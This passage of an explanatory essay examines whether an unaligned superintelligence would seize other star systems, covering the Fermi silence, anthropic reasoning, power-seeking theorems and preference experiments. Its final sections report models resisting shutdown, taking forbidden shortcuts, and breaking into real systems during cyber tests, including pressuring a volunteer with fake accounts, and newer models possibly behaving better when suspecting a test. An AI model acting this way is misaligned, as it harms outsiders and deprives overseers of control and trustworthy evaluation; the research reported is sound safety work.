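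That could explain why astronomers hear no radio signals, but not why they see no machines. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article on the interstellar exploration site Centauri Dreams, replies that the activities of machines that replaced their makers should be visible too.

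Garrett's own figures imply that a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century, or roughly 100 million times in 10 billion years. If other galaxies are similar, Kipping's result for slow probes means that spreading AIs would already fill half the universe if more than about one civilisation in 100 trillion had produced one. AI can therefore be the filter only if it is almost always destroyed along with its makers, as in the nuclear war, or almost never leaves its home system. In either case humanity would still lose its future, but the AI would not spread to other stars.

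Machines might also spread without anyone noticing. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes 10-kilogram probes that travel at 1 percent of light speed and hibernate for most of their existence. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which is little for a spacefaring industry, and they could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev was responding to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AIs would give up galactic expansion because the desire for it comes from prestige and romance. Ivliev grants that AIs might not want an empire, but he thinks they would still want backups of their knowledge, since one disaster can destroy everything kept in one place and the probes need so little energy. He thinks they would limit the probes' replication, because it is dangerous if uncontrolled.

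Ivliev does not conclude that such probes are here. He thinks it more likely that no civilisation capable of building them ever arose close enough to reach us, because otherwise every old civilisation would have to hide, hold back or spread very thinly. He still recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive objects.

His hypothesis weakens Hart's argument, since a few dormant probes would not have stopped people from evolving, and nobody has searched the Solar System thoroughly. It weakens the argument much less for an AI that tries to acquire as much energy and matter as it can, for reasons given in the next section. Such an AI would surround stars with collectors, which would give off waste heat in the infrared. Ivliev cites a survey of WISE space telescope data that found no galaxy obviously dominated by such activity. If AIs usually spread as quietly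 as he suggests, they leave nearly all of each galaxy unused, and the cosmic loss is much smaller than proponents of the argument from astronomical stakes claim.

### Reasoning from our own existence

Only observers who live somewhere that has not been overrun can ask why the Earth has not been. How much this matters depends on a disputed question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, while under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked from all possible observers. The second assumption favours theories on which more observers are in your position.

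A hypothetical universe has 1,000 places where a civilisation could by now have reached our stage, all too far apart for their civilisations to notice one another. Before looking at the sky, you consider three theories equally likely.

| Theory | Civilisations at our stage | Probability under self-sampling | Probability under self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations arise everywhere, and their AIs do not spread | 1,000 | 33.3% | 98.9% |
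| Civilisations arise everywhere, but fast-moving AIs have taken all except 10 places | 10 | 33.3% | 1.0% |
| Only one civilisation arises, and its AI will spread | 1 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

In all three cases, every civilisation at our stage sees an empty sky. If only these civilisations count as observers, self-sampling leaves the probability that AIs spread at 67 percent, while self-indication cuts it to about 1 percent. But if the AIs in the second theory moved slowly, the ten remaining civilisations would see them coming, and an empty sky would count against that theory under either assumption.

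Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, applied self-indication to a full cosmological model with two unknown quantities: q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand across the cosmos, and v, the highest practical speed of expansion. They found that one should divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³, then rescale the results to sum to one. Low values become more probable because they leave more room for civilisations like ours. For example, someone who began by thinking speeds of 10 and 90 percent of light speed equally likely should end up 99.9 percent confident in the lower one.

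A perfect search of the sky that found nobody would cancel the shift in v, because slow expansions would have been visible, but it would not restore the estimate of q. An empty sky limits how many civilisations expand, and that number could be low either because civilisations are rare or because few of them succeed. Self-indication still favours the second explanation, which allows for more civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord conclude that every independent danger common to civilisations at our stage is more likely to stop us than we thought. The estimate of q would recover only if humanity began to expand.

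This is bad news for human survival, but it does not support every kind of AI catastrophe. An AI that killed its makers and then filled a million galaxies would leave no more room for others than its makers would have, so this model counts it as a successful expansion. Self-indication makes that outcome less likely too, and favours futures in which nothing spreads, such as ordinary extinction, collapse or a decision not to expand.

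Kipping applies the same assumption and gets a different result. He supposes that expansions start in fixed proportion to civilisations, so a universe with more civilisations also has more expansions wiping out the places where others could arise. The number of observers is then greatest when 63 percent of the universe is full. Olson and Ord let the proportion vary, which allows many civilisations with very few expansions. Nobody knows whether the proportion should be fixed or allowed to vary. Philosophers also disagree about self-indication, though Olson and Ord suggest a partial test of it. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, their pessimism about both speed and survival loses credibility.

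The silence is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence built on Earth would do. It is strong evidence against a universe where civilisations are common and even a tiny share of them produce slow, conspicuous expansions. It is much weaker evidence about fast expansions, and it is consistent with our being the first civilisation in our region.

### How other civilisations would change the stakes

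If nobody else exists within reach, everything humanity might do with those galaxies depends on what happens on Earth. If there are other civilisations, humanity would have fewer galaxies. If each grabby civilisation ends up with 100,000 to 30 million, humanity's share would be several hundred to 200,000 times smaller than the 20 billion that Ord counted within reach. The comparison is rough because the two counts include different numbers of small galaxies. The stakes would still be enormous at the lowest figure, which amounts to about 10 trillion stars.

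Neighbours might also take over the region if humanity died out. Suppose the region would be worth 100 units if humans used it and 60 if the neighbours did. An asteroid that killed everyone would then reduce the region's value by 40 units. If an AI killed everyone, occupied the region and did nothing worthwhile with it, all 100 units would be lost, because the AI would keep the neighbours out. But if the neighbours are themselves runaway AIs whose use of the region would be worth nothing, all 100 units would be lost after the asteroid too.

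An expanding AI could destroy civilisations too young to defend themselves and prevent intelligent life from evolving on other planets. A calculation that counts only humanity's future leaves out both losses. There would be many such victims in the crowded universe that self-indication favours, and perhaps none in a sparsely populated one. Human expansion could do some of the same harm. Hart expected cultures descended from ours to occupy most of the habitable planets in the galaxy, and settlement by people would prevent whatever might have evolved there just as settlement by machines would.

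## Theories of why an unaligned AI would take more than the Earth

The third premise of the argument from astronomical stakes is that an unaligned superintelligence would want to spread through space, which doesn't follow from its being able to. The case for this premise is mostly theoretical. It begins with the claims that being intelligent does not give an AI any particular goal and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

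### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He therefore rejects the common expectation that a very intelligent machine would work out for itself that killing everyone is wrong, or that covering galaxies with machinery is pointless. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

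Some philosophers believe in moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they are right, because an AI could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. It might also have another desire strong enough to override the moral motivation.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and is little help in predicting which ones people will build. Developers do not choose goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. In 2012, before developers trained AI on enormous amounts of human writing, Bostrom thought a goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values.

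### Means that suit many goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom agreed with the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with many different aims fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, though nobody has a drive to do so.

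In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom lists five means that would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it continues to exist, continues to want digits of pi, becomes better at reasoning, has better technology, and has more matter and energy for computers. People could interfere with each of these, and their bodies and cities are made of usable matter. Bostrom concludes that such an AI would often have reason to remove people. In his 2014 book, he suggested that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

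### When more is always better

So far the argument gives an AI a reason to want some resources, which might mean only a data centre and a power station. To want the stars as well, it needs a goal that extra matter and energy always serve better, or some indirect reason to continue once its goal is nearly met. Let R be the number of stars it controls. The value of R, by the AI's own standards, might rise in proportion or level off:

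u(R) = R, or u(R) = R / (R + 1)

| Stars controlled | Value if proportional | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 1 | 0.5 |
| The Milky Way (about 10¹¹ stars) | 10¹¹ | 1 − 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 billion such galaxies | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

The proportional AI would accept terrible odds, since a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the Milky Way is worth a hundred times as much to it as having the Sun for certain. One star already gives the other AI half of everything it could ever want, so it would refuse any gamble on the galaxy with less than an even chance of success, and would probably accept a star if people offered it one.

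Bostrom argues that even an AI with modest aims might expand without limit. One successful self-replicating probe could start the settlement of everything within reach, so expansion would take very few resources and even a tiny gain would justify it. For example, an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could never be completely certain it had made 32, so it could keep using new resources to check.

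The paperclip case works only if, as Bostrom says, the AI has no better option and loses nothing relevant by expanding. With the second formula, going from the Milky Way to 4 billion galaxies adds about one part in 100 billion to the value. If sending the probes raised the AI's risk of losing everything by one in 10 billion, it would do better to stay. Distant colonies whose goals had drifted could pose such a risk, and Bostrom says that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might leave some technologies undeveloped. But staying at home is risky too, since another civilisation might take the empty galaxies and attack from them. Nobody knows which danger is greater, so it is unclear whether an AI of this kind would expand for safety.

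### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power in a state s as

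Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward in s itself, and the formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals.

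A small decision tree, simplified from one of theirs, gives the idea. The agent makes one choice and cannot go back:

- Shut down, and remain in that state forever.
- Go left, to a room with one state where it can stay.
- Go right, to a room with two states where it can stay, and move freely between them.

Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximize its average reward over a very long time. It will settle in the best of the four final states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is the best choice in a quarter of cases, going left in another quarter, and going right, which leads to two of the states, in half. The expected reward after shutting down is 1/2, while the better of the two states on the right has an expected reward of 2/3. With n states to choose from, the expected reward of the best one is n/(n + 1).

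Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. They count reward functions by taking any one and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. They originally showed that at least half of these rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in the small environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters, in line with the count above. The share could be much higher in a larger environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

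An older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015, is closer to the cosmic claim. In it, the universe consists of separate regions, and the AI can move resources between them. If the AI does not care what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever this yields resources it can use better elsewhere. If it does care, it will still strip the region if using the resources elsewhere gains it more than the largest difference that the region's condition can make to it. Thorstad (2024) explains and criticises the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

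Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to the way he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. He thinks the model gives no reason to expect that an AI would care little about the region where people live. Its designers would presumably try to make it care a great deal, and if they succeeded, it would bring resources into that region from elsewhere. They could also cap the value it can gain, or make it averse to risk.

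### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues said from the start that their results concern optimal policies, and that more work was needed to apply them to the policies real systems learn. They conjectured that agents that care almost as much about later rewards as about present ones would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI will therefore seek power, and that it will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly compare AI to countries, which seek power but do not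 always destroy their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the people living in those competing countries.

To test the theorem, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent might count sheep forever. If the tree above had 97 dream states and three ordinary final states, the best state would lie in Dreamland 97 percent of the time. The theorem would imply that most agents go there and stay. If so, engineers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If not, because a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

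He also objects to the swapping of rewards. A person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her has one good option and one bad one. Adding blackmail and murder makes most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, but it does not make a decent person more likely to commit one. Like that person, an AI that has learned its values through training did not draw them at random.

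This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It is weaker against an AI already known to be unaligned, because its training has failed in some way and the question is how badly. Thorstad gives a mild example, an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much, which would be unaligned but need not harm anyone. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. A chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do when acting on its own, so researchers have to test that behaviour separately.

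Gallow grants the assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. Given any two courses of action, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some biases appear. The agent somewhat prefers actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its present desires, and actions that may give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards survival. If an agent with random desires can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives, it is much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin that way.

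This result depends largely on how Gallow defines random desires. Under that definition, how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, so an agent that would love a world with a million computed digits of pi is no more likely to love one with two million. The goals people give machines usually have more of a pattern, and if the pattern is that more of something is better, extra resources will nearly always help. How often training produces such goals is an empirical question, and Gallow ends by calling for research on the desires future AIs are likely to have.

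Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He models an agent that moves through a decision tree towards one of several outcomes. Often nobody can say which of two branches gives the agent more power, because each leads to outcomes that the other does not. In those cases the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can do at least as well as it could on any other branch, whatever its goals, provided it does not mind how it gets there. This result supports the cosmic claim in the case that matters most to it, a superintelligence with no rivals. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because aligning AI may not be hard.

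### The Sun, and the price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares also argues that the Sun is worth taking. If an AI encloses it or pulls it apart, everything on Earth dies, whether or not the AI has any use for human bodies. An indifferent AI can take the Earth as well. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against that forever. He doesn't expect them to survive as trading partners either, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into something more useful to trade with.

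His suggestion that an AI could burn living things to reach more galaxies relies on a figure he gives from memory, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. If so, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The whole Sun gives off that much in less than half a thousandth of a second, so burning life could help an AI only before it had built its solar collectors.

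The Earth's share of sunlight is just as small. Sunlight spreads over a sphere with a radius d equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres, and the Earth blocks a disc with a radius r of about 6,371 kilometres:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. This is about one part in 10³⁰ of the output of all the stars in 4 billion galaxies.

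A commenter under the essay, whom other readers call Paul, estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, counting the delay it would avoid. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by about a month. At Ord's rate of about three lost galaxies a year, that delay would lose it a quarter of one galaxy, out of billions. Another commenter suggests that an advanced AI could guard against a human-built rival by assigning several superintelligent police to every person, using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

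None of this protects people if the AI is completely indifferent to them. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would still take a quarter of a galaxy, which is billions of stars. But sparing people would take such a small share of its resources that even slight concern for them could be enough. In the regional model, people survive if c, the AI's concern for them, is larger than the value it could get elsewhere from a billionth of its resources. Paul points out that humanity would gladly spend more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things, including the treatment of fictional characters. He knows of no plausible theory of AI minds that would justify confidence that an AI will not care at all.

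Soares answers that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI with a slight interest in something like people might replace them with an improved version, much as humans who wanted to preserve nature might first remove the suffering from it. He accepts that people might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but says he has not thought much about which, because he cares far more about the rest of the universe.

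Sparing humans would take few resources, but that protects them less during a takeover than after one. Paul thinks humans would most likely die because AIs were fighting one another. A few days' head start means almost nothing to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it, but it could decide a war. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting.

### Surviving without the stars

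If sparing people takes few resources, humanity is more likely to survive and lose only its chance to expand into space. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people will probably end up with a tiny share of the reachable universe if AI development continues on its present course. Advanced AIs, it argues, would have no use for people and so no reason to mistreat them for profit, as farms mistreat animals. If training on human writing gave the AIs even slight goodwill, they might keep people alive and comfortable, just as we would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so took almost no resources.

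Life on that share could be very good. But its fixed supply of matter would limit how far any human mind could develop, and people would have only a small store of energy to live on after the stars burned out. Those limits would be permanent, since the AIs would already hold every other galaxy in reach.

Humanity's share might still be large by present standards, since a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies. If the value of humanity's future rises in proportion to its resources, losing the rest is an existential catastrophe almost as complete as extinction. But if that value levels off as resources grow, four galaxies might be enough to achieve most of it.

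One commenter objects that the scenario depends on a fragile balance, because AIs that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share power. The balance looks less fragile in terms of resources. An AI willing to give people anything between a billionth and a hundredth of its resources would produce this outcome, and the top of that range is 10 million times the bottom.

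A better objection is that an AI might not spare the Earth even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. Another commenter repeats Yudkowsky's comparison with asking a billionaire for money. The Earth's share of sunlight corresponds to $45 out of a $100 billion fortune, and most people who ask for $45 will not get it. The essay's author replies that billionaires receive far more requests than they can afford to grant, while humanity is a single, conspicuous case. Even so, an AI in a hurry might use up the Earth first, keeping only people's genetic data and the contents of the internet so that it could restart humanity later. The author admits that this would preserve humanity's future but kill everyone now alive.

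### Trade and property

Even AIs that care nothing for people might leave them their property. Fighting is destructive and risky, so parties with different aims and unequal strength often do better by trading. AIs could become enormously rich by selling their work, without robbing people who were no threat to them. They would also have a selfish reason to respect property, because each generation of AIs will be overtaken by the next. If the strong are allowed to rob the weak today, today's AIs can expect to be robbed later. Most societies do not seize the savings of everyone over 80 for similar reasons. If AIs respected property, people who could no longer earn anything might live on investments and pensions.

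This argument needs many AIs with roughly balanced power. A single AI stronger than all the others combined would have no reason to fear that taking human property would encourage others to take its own. A group of AIs could also agree to divide up human property while respecting one another's, since the two would be easy to tell apart. In human history, weaker groups that held valuable resources and had little to trade have often fared badly, even when their stronger neighbours were divided.

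Property rules do even less to protect the rest of the universe, because nobody owns the other galaxies yet. AIs could obey every law on Earth and still claim them all. If people held 0.01 percent of the galaxies through their investments, they would have about 400,000 and be enormously rich, but AIs would control the rest. Competition might also speed up the expansion, since an AI that waited could find nothing left to claim.

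### AIs that stay put

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that a superintelligence built by human designers would sooner or later stop acting. His example is a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle, scoring 100 points for putting the tiles in order and losing one point for each move. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule, it can make every position score infinity. No sequence of moves can beat that score, so the program then has no reason to do anything. Menezes thinks that no safeguard designed by humans could stop a superintelligence from finding this shortcut, and that only AIs that had evolved under pressure to survive would keep acting.

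Bostrom would reply that an AI judges such a change by the goals it has now. If it wants the tiles in order, it will see rewriting the rule as a failure, because the tiles would still be out of order. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list, agrees that agents will often have reason to preserve their desires. The shortcut appeals only to an AI that wants the score itself. Even that AI might want spare parts, energy and protection from anyone who could switch it off, if its score had to stay high over time. Menezes also concedes that a designed AI might set off an evolving system before it found the shortcut. Better safeguards would leave more time for this, so he concludes that they could make the AI more dangerous.

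Limited goals are a more promising reason to think an AI would stay on Earth. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. Unlike the AI with 32 paperclips, it cannot improve the result by checking later, because checking cannot make the delivery any earlier. A goal limited to one region of space is a weaker reason to stay, since distant resources might help the AI defend that region, at least if they are close enough for colonies to send something back.

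An AI might also discount the future, valuing resources less the later it gets them. Bostrom answers that this would not stop it from expanding. Resources gained in 100 million years would be worth close to nothing today, but so would the resources it would spend on sending a probe at that time. This argument works for short trips. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a star that takes ten years to reach keeps about 90 percent of its value, and an AI could cross the Milky Way one star at a time.

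The argument for expansion fails for long trips if the AI discounts the future, because it spends resources on the probe at launch and gets nothing until the probe arrives. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, a trip of some 3 million years at 80 percent of light speed. Even at a discount rate of 0.01 percent a year, the wait would divide the galaxy's value to the AI by more than 10¹³⁰. Unless stray stars along the way could serve as stepping stones, the AI would settle the Milky Way and go no further. People on Earth would be no safer, because, as Paul notes, an impatient AI might refuse to slow its expansion for their sake.

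An AI that stopped acting would be useless to its developers, who would switch it off and train others until one kept pursuing its goals. If many groups build superintelligences, most might have modest goals and leave the stars unclaimed, but one with larger goals could take them unless the others had a reason to stop it.

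## Experiments and incidents with today's AI systems

Whether an unaligned superintelligence would take control of other star systems depends on the goals it acquires in training, which theory alone cannot predict. Researchers can at least test whether current language models have consistent preferences, how far into the future those preferences extend, and whether the models bypass restrictions to complete a task. In 2026, several models also broke into real computer systems during tests, giving investigators evidence of behavior that no one had staged.

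### Measuring what models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each outcome then got an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible with the formula

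P(x preferred to y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 percent of the time.

A model without real preferences would often choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. The largest models also followed their rankings in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Larger models had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, these preferences come largely from human writing and are very unlike the random goals in the power-seeking theorems.

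The results on power are mixed. Larger models mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some still favoured such outcomes. Models of all sizes moderately liked other kinds of power. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Bostrom's list of convergent means would predict, but this does not show that they would resist such a change in practice.

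The cosmic claim also depends on patience, because an AI that discounts the future at even 0.01 percent a year would place almost no value on reaching the Andromeda galaxy. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other sum in 1 to 60 months. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of t years divides a reward's value by 1 + kt, and the curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Exponential discounting instead divides the value by the same factor every year. Suppose a five-year delay halves a reward's value under both rules. After a three-million-year trip, the hyperbolic rule divides Andromeda's value by about 600,000, and the exponential rule divides it by a number with some 180,000 digits. A hyperbolic AI that valued stars in proportion to their number could still find the trip worthwhile.

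That is a large conclusion to draw from questions about money over five years, and the main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. A second result can be extrapolated in the same way. When the choices involved quantities, such as numbers of lives, the value a model placed on them often rose with the logarithm of the quantity. An AI that valued stars this way would gain 87 percent as much from expanding from the Milky Way to 4 billion galaxies as from expanding from the Sun to the Milky Way. It would be more cautious than an AI that valued stars in proportion to their number, but it would still gain from every additional star.

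The consistency has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement with seven of them, and the fitted rankings predicted about 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries shift with the deployment setting. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), forcing a choice between two options makes answers very sensitive to wording, so they generalise poorly. Models can evidently rank outcomes consistently when asked, but it is much less clear that the rankings are goals that would guide them in other work.

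### Testing for instrumental behaviour

The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that give a model the chance to evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour, among other things. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different stages of its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

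Before reinforcement learning, after the model had learned from example answers, 19 of the 76 responses contained power-seeking reasoning. The number rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning and fell to 9 by the end. A larger model of the same family ended at 22 percent, down from 36 percent at the start. In this family at least, rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check did not steadily increase power-seeking. The size of the early peak is doubtful, since a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the responses at that stage. Alparslan and colleagues also warn that such reasoning in a response does not prove that the model has a matching goal.

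Shutdown tests have a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models were solving a series of maths problems when they received an order to shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain the result. A model told both to finish the problems and to shut down has to disobey one order, and choosing to finish doesn't necessarily mean that it values its own survival.

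In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of budget, and the model could ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each task came in eight versions, most of which forbade the shortcut, and each model attempted every version three times.

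The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, and the rate among the other eight models was about 2 percent. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that models break rules mainly when they cannot finish the task otherwise, though even then they usually do not break them.

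### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that were very hard or impossible to complete within the rules. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined four cases. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

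In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. Anthropic thinks its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.

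Another case arose in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

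OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly grouped such cases together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, while errors had put Anthropic's and Meta's models online. In Martin's view, the cases shared a lack of monitoring.

### Motive

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue, and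 had recklessly pursued the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other AIs and no attempt to avoid oversight. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate investigation.

AISI reached a similar view of its own case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the model in a simulation, adding to its notes on its earlier work up to 16 statements indicating that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked in the same situation, it would say that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The model's reasoning errors all supported the conclusion that the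 volunteer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the task, but call this "difficult to analyse".

They then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar opportunities.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
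| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles rather than principle, and a more capable model would face fewer of those obstacles.

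### The case that models mostly do what people want

A more reassuring interpretation is that these incidents are rare failures under extreme conditions. The models were told to attack something, safeguards were off, and some runs lasted more than a day. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards apply. It searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and found no other case of similar severity. But the records it lists came from testing and training, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary use. The tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resemble everyday work more closely, and eight of the ten models in those tests almost always followed the rules.

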